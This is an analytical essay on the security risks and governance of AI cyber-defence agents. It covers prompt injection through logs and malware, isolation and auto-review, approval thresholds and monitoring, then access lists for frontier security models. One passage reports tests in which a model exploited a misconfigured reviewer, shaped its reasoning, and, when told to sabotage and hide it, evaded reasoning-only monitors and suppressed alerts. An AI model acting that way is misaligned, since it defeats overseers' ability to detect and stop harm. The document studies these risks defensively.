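### Why a security agent is exposed

A security agent's daily work includes reading text written by attackers, such as the malware it takes apart, the fraudulent emails it sorts and many of the log entries it examines. Any of these can carry a prompt injection. A general assistant may come across such text only occasionally.

The same agent often holds powerful permissions. To investigate a break-in, it may need to use credentials to get into many machines, inspect them and read confidential records. To contain the break-in, it may need to disconnect a server or disable an account. An intruder who hijacks the agent gets all these permissions, and may attract less notice because staff expect a security tool to open sensitive files. The limits that Nelson and colleagues recommend on access to incident records should therefore cover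 agents as well as staff.

Training can make an agent much harder to trick. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of injection attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, tested both models with 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a given scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

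Gray Swan's figures probably fit a security agent's situation better, because an attacker who can write to a log can make as many attempts as the log has lines. Even at OpenAI's rate of 0.21% per attack, about 330 independent attempts would give the attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once, and the log at Hugging Face held more than 17,000 events. Attempts that repeat one failed instruction wouldn't be independent, so the attacker would have to vary the wording, which a language model can do easily.

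In this respect, defensive AI needs more from its training than a general assistant does. It has to treat everything in the evidence as material to analyse, including text that looks like an order from its owner. Whoever sets its permissions should still assume that it will sometimes fail to do this.

### Limits outside the model

In advice published in August, OpenAI told Daybreak customers to run their agents' security work in isolated environments, without access to sensitive production systems or the open internet, and to test the isolation regularly. It also told them to specify which systems and actions are authorised and to enforce those limits through permission profiles. Such limits work whether or not the model follows them. In the UK institute's test, for instance, an agent with no network connection could not have attempted the two violations that remained after the rules changed.

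Isolation suits some defensive tasks much better than others. A team can copy a piece of malware or a codebase into a closed environment and take out only a report. Incident response is harder to isolate because the systems under investigation are the production systems. One solution is to give the agent that reads the evidence no power to change anything and have a separate, simple program carry out a short list of permitted actions on named machines. Someone who hijacked the agent could then still mislead the investigators, but could not delete their files.

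OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, has a feature called auto-review for actions outside the isolated environment. A second model checks certain commands before they run and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers to use auto-review instead of full-access mode, where the agent runs commands without this check. Organisations can also write their own review policy, and a security team will probably need to, since a policy written for ordinary programmers might block the team's normal work.

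The reviewer is itself a model and can make mistakes. Its configuration can also have gaps. In a test where OpenAI deliberately misconfigured the reviewer, Sol exploited such gaps in 0.3% of runs. Auto-review is therefore a useful addition to isolation but a poor replacement for it.

OpenAI recommends human oversight for riskier work, and Anthropic requires a person to approve every patch that Claude Security suggests. In OpenAI's office tests, Sol's rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% with instructions on when to ask for approval. Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, perhaps because it was already asking in the clearest cases. Such instructions also don't help when an agent fails to notice an action's consequences, so the permission system, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

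### Waiting for approval during an attack

Approval takes time, and some attacks do most of their damage quickly. The thieves took $6.34 billion from Binance in just under four hours, an average of more than $26 million a minute. At that rate, waiting 15 minutes for a manager to approve a halt would have cost about $400 million.

If an agent could detect such a theft and suspend withdrawals, but only 1 in 100 of its alarms was real, waiting 15 minutes for a person's approval would cost an average of about $4 million per alarm. If a needless 15-minute suspension costs the exchange less than that, the agent should suspend withdrawals first and let a person decide whether to resume them. The calculation assumes that the suspension would stop the theft completely and that the person would answer within 15 minutes. It also uses an exceptionally large theft. Most companies lose money far more slowly,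 and against an intruder who stays for days, as at Hugging Face, a short wait for approval makes little difference.

How easily a team can undo an action matters more. Suspending a key, isolating one laptop or pausing withdrawals for a few minutes does limited harm if the agent is wrong. Deleting data can't be reversed, and installing a faulty patch or shutting down a hospital system could hurt people before anyone corrected it. It makes sense to let an agent take easily reversed steps alone and require approval for the rest.

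The permissions can also be limited to protective actions. An agent that can stop withdrawals but can't make them is of little use to a thief. Someone who hijacked it could still cause an outage, or trigger so many needless suspensions that staff turned the agent off before the real attack. A cap on how much the agent can do without approval would help. For example, it might isolate up to five machines in an hour and need a person's agreement for the sixth.

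### Monitoring and its false alarms

OpenAI monitors all customer use of Astra that involves tools. A set of classifiers checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then be able to review the action and continue, but tasks run through OpenAI's API end. Many security agents run through the API, often at night, so nobody may be there to restart one that stops halfway through containing an intrusion.

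OpenAI warned before the launch that its safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long-running tasks. The company conceded that limiting Astra's security abilities would prevent some honest work on vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. But its production safeguards were off during the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that they would have prevented it.

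A monitor's false alarms are likely to outnumber its real ones, as with the intrusion detectors that Axelsson studied. OpenAI's monitor flagged about 1 in 1,600 of Astra's simulated coding tasks. If that were the true rate, a monitor that caught every case and wrongly stopped only 0.5% of the other tasks would produce eight false alarms for each real one. The ratio could easily be worse in security, where authorised work includes opening other people's files and testing stolen passwords. A monitor would do better if it had the same list of permitted systems and actions as the agent. It could then allow an authorised test on a listed server and stop the same test on an unlisted one.

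Monitoring also depends on what the model reveals. Astra tends to write shorter, less informative reasoning than Sol and can control it more easily. When OpenAI gave the models rules about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra followed them 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%, in reasoning of similar length. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that this is a general trend among frontier models.

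OpenAI also told Astra to carry out sabotage in a copy of OpenAI's systems and hide what it had done. Astra was substantially better than Sol at getting past monitors that had access only to the model's reasoning. It also sometimes kept OpenAI's production monitoring from raising the kind of alert that pages the security team. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. This caveat is less reassuring for a security agent than for most other agents, because someone who hijacked the agent could give it the same instruction.

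Monitors did much better when they could see what Astra had done as well as what it had written. Evasion almost never succeeded against a monitor built for the test with access to the full record. A defender can't choose how openly a model reasons, but can log every command the agent runs and deny the agent permission to change the log.

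## Who decides who counts as a defender

Defenders need access to an agent before they can limit and log its actions. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided on their own who could use their strongest security models. The US government began taking part in those decisions in June. In August, some independent researchers said OpenAI had taken away their access.

### The government's approvals in June

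In early June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed federal agencies to set up a framework for companies to voluntarily show the government powerful new models up to 30 days before release (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). About ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone.

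On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government had approved a limited release of Mythos 5, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The numbers below come from *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

| | GPT-5.6 | Claude Mythos 5 |
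|---|---|---|
| Admitted on 26 June | About 20 organisations | Roughly 100 companies and federal agencies |
| Who they were | Not disclosed | "Cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" |
| What the government used | A request | Export controls, which it partly lifted |
| What came next | General release on 9 July | Return of Fable 5, the public version, within days |

It isn't clear how much say the government had in choosing who got access to GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the customers as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI told Fortune that it shared names and the government gave feedback. But The Next Web (2026) reports that the government approved each name, and calls GPT‑5.6 Sol the first American frontier model released under a government-managed access list. A company left off the list would need to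 know which account is right to know whether to ask OpenAI or the government to reconsider.

The legal basis was weak in OpenAI's case. The executive order made participation voluntary, and the agencies had not yet built the framework. Export controls gave the government power over Anthropic. OpenAI had just seen its rival lose two models, so it had a good reason to agree to a request. No other law provided a stronger basis. According to Just Security, only California and New York have imposed enforceable duties on frontier developers, and neither state's law lets regulators halt a deployment.

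Critics objected mainly to the lack of rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime", and others pointed out that it had no published criteria and no way to appeal. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out", company by company. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action that had shut down Fable.

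The government's reason was national security. Officials feared that malicious hackers or hostile states would use such models against critical networks. The fear had some basis, because Anthropic itself had warned that attackers might exploit Mythos's ability to find flaws. The government released the more powerful Mythos 5 before Fable 5, which makes sense if the worry was who could use the model, because Anthropic had vetted the users of Mythos and anyone could sign up for Fable. A government may also know things about an applicant that a vendor can't, such as whether a foreign intelligence service controls it. This supports letting officials object to particular applicants, but it gives much less support to a list whose criteria outsiders can't read.

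### Defenders who were not on the list

Most of OpenAI's customers lost little in practice. They kept GPT-5.5, and the restriction on GPT-5.6 ended after 13 days, when the administration approved a broad release (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI still objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners" and should not become the default.

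The short list also limited what OpenAI could learn from the preview, which was meant to show whether its safeguards let legitimate users finish normal work. Twenty organisations are a poor sample for that, and OpenAI didn't say what kind they were, so there may have been few security teams among them. If no small hospital took part, for example, OpenAI could easily have missed a filter that blocks a small hospital's incident responder.

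Anthropic's customers lost more access. Everyone lost access to Fable 5 until July, and about 100 organisations were approved for Mythos 5, roughly half the number that had joined Project Glasswing. It is unclear how many of Glasswing's foreign members were among those approved.

Nationality is a crude way to sort defenders. A bank in Brazil and a bank in Ohio may run the same software, and a flaw that the Brazilian bank reports gets fixed for both. The rule also covered foreign nationals regardless of their work. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers as anxious about their security and cites earlier cyber crises to argue that they are stronger together. Joint bargaining might win them places in a vendor's programme, but it wouldn't have helped in June, when the vendor was not free to admit them.

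Since then, access abroad has grown mostly through institutions. The cybersecurity publication teiss describes plans to give OpenAI's security model to European businesses, governments and EU bodies. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reported that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month. These arrangements suit a national agency, but a four-person security firm in Nairobi has no alliance to apply through and depends on the ordinary application form.

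Small organisations in the United States have a similar problem, though money has helped some of them. In April, OpenAI committed $10 million in credits, the first of which went to the software security companies Socket and Semgrep. The $1 billion it committed in September is available in the US and abroad. In OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, published on 27 August, more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face, asked governments to speed up trusted access and to help hospitals, water utilities and local governments. Nearly all the signatories are companies, many of them large or in the security business, so the organisations that most need help had little part in the request.

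### The August withdrawals

TechCrunch reported in August that independent researchers said OpenAI had withdrawn their access to its programme for defenders. Axios had covered the programme's expansion days earlier, on 10 August. OpenAI was changing its tiers and tightening its login rules at about that time, so the new rules could explain some of the withdrawals, as could failed identity checks or suspected misuse. TechInformed notes that OpenAI's April plan allowed it to downgrade or remove access where it detected abuse.

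The complaints don't establish that OpenAI treated anyone wrongly, but they do show why researchers need a reason, because without one they can only guess how to respond. A researcher who has failed an identity check can send another document, and one who no longer qualifies can apply to a different vendor. A researcher whom OpenAI suspects of an attack needs to explain what they were testing and who authorised it.

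OpenAI's help page for Daybreak covers verification, account security and missing model access. On it, OpenAI tells approved individuals to check their eligibility online before they contact support. The page can help with account problems, but it doesn't by itself get anyone to reconsider a deliberate removal. That requires a person with the power to reverse the decision.

Independent researchers also have fewer ways than companies to recover from losing access. A bank can call its account manager and has probably bought a second model, while a researcher often has one account and no contract. If a researcher loses access while confirming a flaw in software that millions of people use, the maintainer gets a weaker or later report. OpenAI's November offer of early access to Astra did include individual researchers.

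### Vendors, officials or nobody

In April, OpenAI argued that nobody should decide centrally who may defend themselves. Its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Axios contrasted this with Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations.

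OpenAI and Anthropic never differed as much as the slogan suggested, because OpenAI gave its cyber-permissive models only to users it had vetted, and Anthropic later opened its own programme to individuals. OpenAI's April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, doesn't oppose vetting, and is consistent with OpenAI's own vetting if one reads it as opposing a fixed list of favoured organisations. But a vendor that sets the tests, judges the applicants and can later remove them is still deciding centrally who counts as a defender, however many people it admits.

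Both companies also have a commercial interest in who counts as a defender. OpenAI sells Codex Security and Anthropic sells Claude Security, so each decides whether firms that compete with its products may use its strongest model. I know of no evidence that either has refused a competitor for that reason, but secret criteria would make such a refusal very hard to detect.

Another answer is that nobody should decide. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders gain more than attackers from wide access, because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack. He wants vendors to offer their strongest security abilities widely, monitor for abuse and respond fast. He argues that attackers will mostly avoid monitored models and can use open-weight ones that are only a few months behind. He also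 wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, because he considers it riskier for Western infrastructure to depend on models that China controls.

His point about open-weight models is strong, and Hugging Face's investigators relied on one when hosted models blocked them. Two of his other points have held up badly. He wrote on 1 July that AI had so far mostly improved existing tactics, but eight days later AI agents began breaking into Hugging Face. Attackers do use hosted models, sometimes through accounts stolen from business customers. Monitoring may catch them, but a few months' lead in building exploits helps defenders who need that time to install patches.

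### OpenAI's October blueprint and its rivals

Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a first blueprint for federal rules within a day of the June executive order. OpenAI's second blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, followed on 21 October and deals with defenders. It describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage before strong offensive abilities become widely available.

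In a blueprint that draws on the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI says governments should require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers of frontier models, services that host and run models, organisations that offer AI to end users, and the users themselves. It also wants investment in defence, stronger public institutions, and action on old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. As part of this, it wants defenders to have access to advanced AI.

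If a government required hosting services to check their customers, defenders who rent an open-weight model to avoid vetting might face the same questions from the host as from OpenAI. A team that runs the model on its own hardware would avoid these checks because it has no host.

McKinney and Python (2026) put more of the blame on the AI companies. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, they argue that large companies neglected basic precautions when testing models on internet-connected systems and did not notice most of the resulting breaches until long afterwards. This weakens the companies' claim to be the best judges of who can handle a dangerous model safely. Applicants for the strictest tiers must attest to network controls that would have been useful in OpenAI's own tests.

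Several competing proposals would give the public or the government a larger role:

- **Public rules for early access.** Four Comcast employees, in a paper published by Aspen Digital, compare the problem to vulnerability disclosure, which was chaotic until researchers and companies agreed on common rules. They want public answers on who is eligible, what participants must do, in what order they get access, who coordinates it and who sets the rules.
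- **Government leadership.** Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, regard the vendors' programmes as important but too limited in scope, and want the administration to lead an effort to expand them.
- **Distribution at scale.** An article in Lawfare likens access for a trusted few to a quarantine that buys time, and calls for a push like the one that produced Covid vaccines, to turn models into tools and get them to defenders. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* similarly combines trusted access with help in prioritising and repairing flaws.

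In June, the software industry group BSA (2026) asked for a "structured and predictable process" that would let trusted defenders patch critical flaws before a model's release, but the government's approvals later that month were neither structured nor predictable.

The Comcast paper is the most specific about fairness. It warns that vendors will leave gaps if they choose who gets access, because no vendor can see all the technology in critical infrastructure. It also warns that giving access to only some firms in a sector distorts competition. Its eligibility test favours organisations whose failure would harm the public, or whose technology is especially likely to reveal important flaws. Comcast would do well under that test, but an independent researcher with a good record and no infrastructure might not. None of the five questions covers how to challenge a refusal.

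### What fair vetting would need

Publishing criteria is the easiest part. Anthropic already states what evidence each of its tiers requires, so a small firm can see what it lacks before it applies. The June approvals had nothing comparable. Published criteria also help impostors prepare, but the useful evidence, such as a client the vendor can telephone, is hard to fake even for someone who knows what is required.

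Reasons for refusal need more care, because a detailed explanation could teach an attacker how the vendor detects misuse. The vendor could name the kind of problem (unverified identity, ineligible work, an unmet security requirement or suspected misuse) without describing the signal that revealed it. If a government objects on secret grounds, even that may be too much to disclose. The applicant would then have no protection against a mistake unless someone independent of both the officials and the vendor saw the evidence.

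Mistakes will be common if access grows to the hundreds of thousands of users that Anthropic thinks will need it. If 200,000 honest people applied and 5% were wrongly refused, 10,000 would need an appeal. At an hour each, six full-time reviewers could hear them all in about a year, which companies of Anthropic's size can afford. Anthropic already offers an appeal, but a defender in the middle of a breach couldn't wait in that queue and would need a separate, faster route.

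Keeping defenders' access uninterrupted is the hardest requirement to meet. A vendor that suspects a thief has taken over an account can't leave the account's full permissions in place while it investigates. It could immediately withdraw help with exploit development but leave log reading and malware explanation available until a person has reviewed the case. An incident responder could then continue most of their work, and a thief would lose the most dangerous help. When access changes for other reasons, such as a new eligibility rule, the vendor could give notice and let members finish an incident or a disclosure under the old terms.

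None of this protects a defender when a government removes the model. The usual precaution is a second vendor, but on 26 June the newest models of both OpenAI and Anthropic were restricted. A security team that needs guaranteed access therefore has to keep a model on its own machines and accept that it will probably be some months behind the one it lost.
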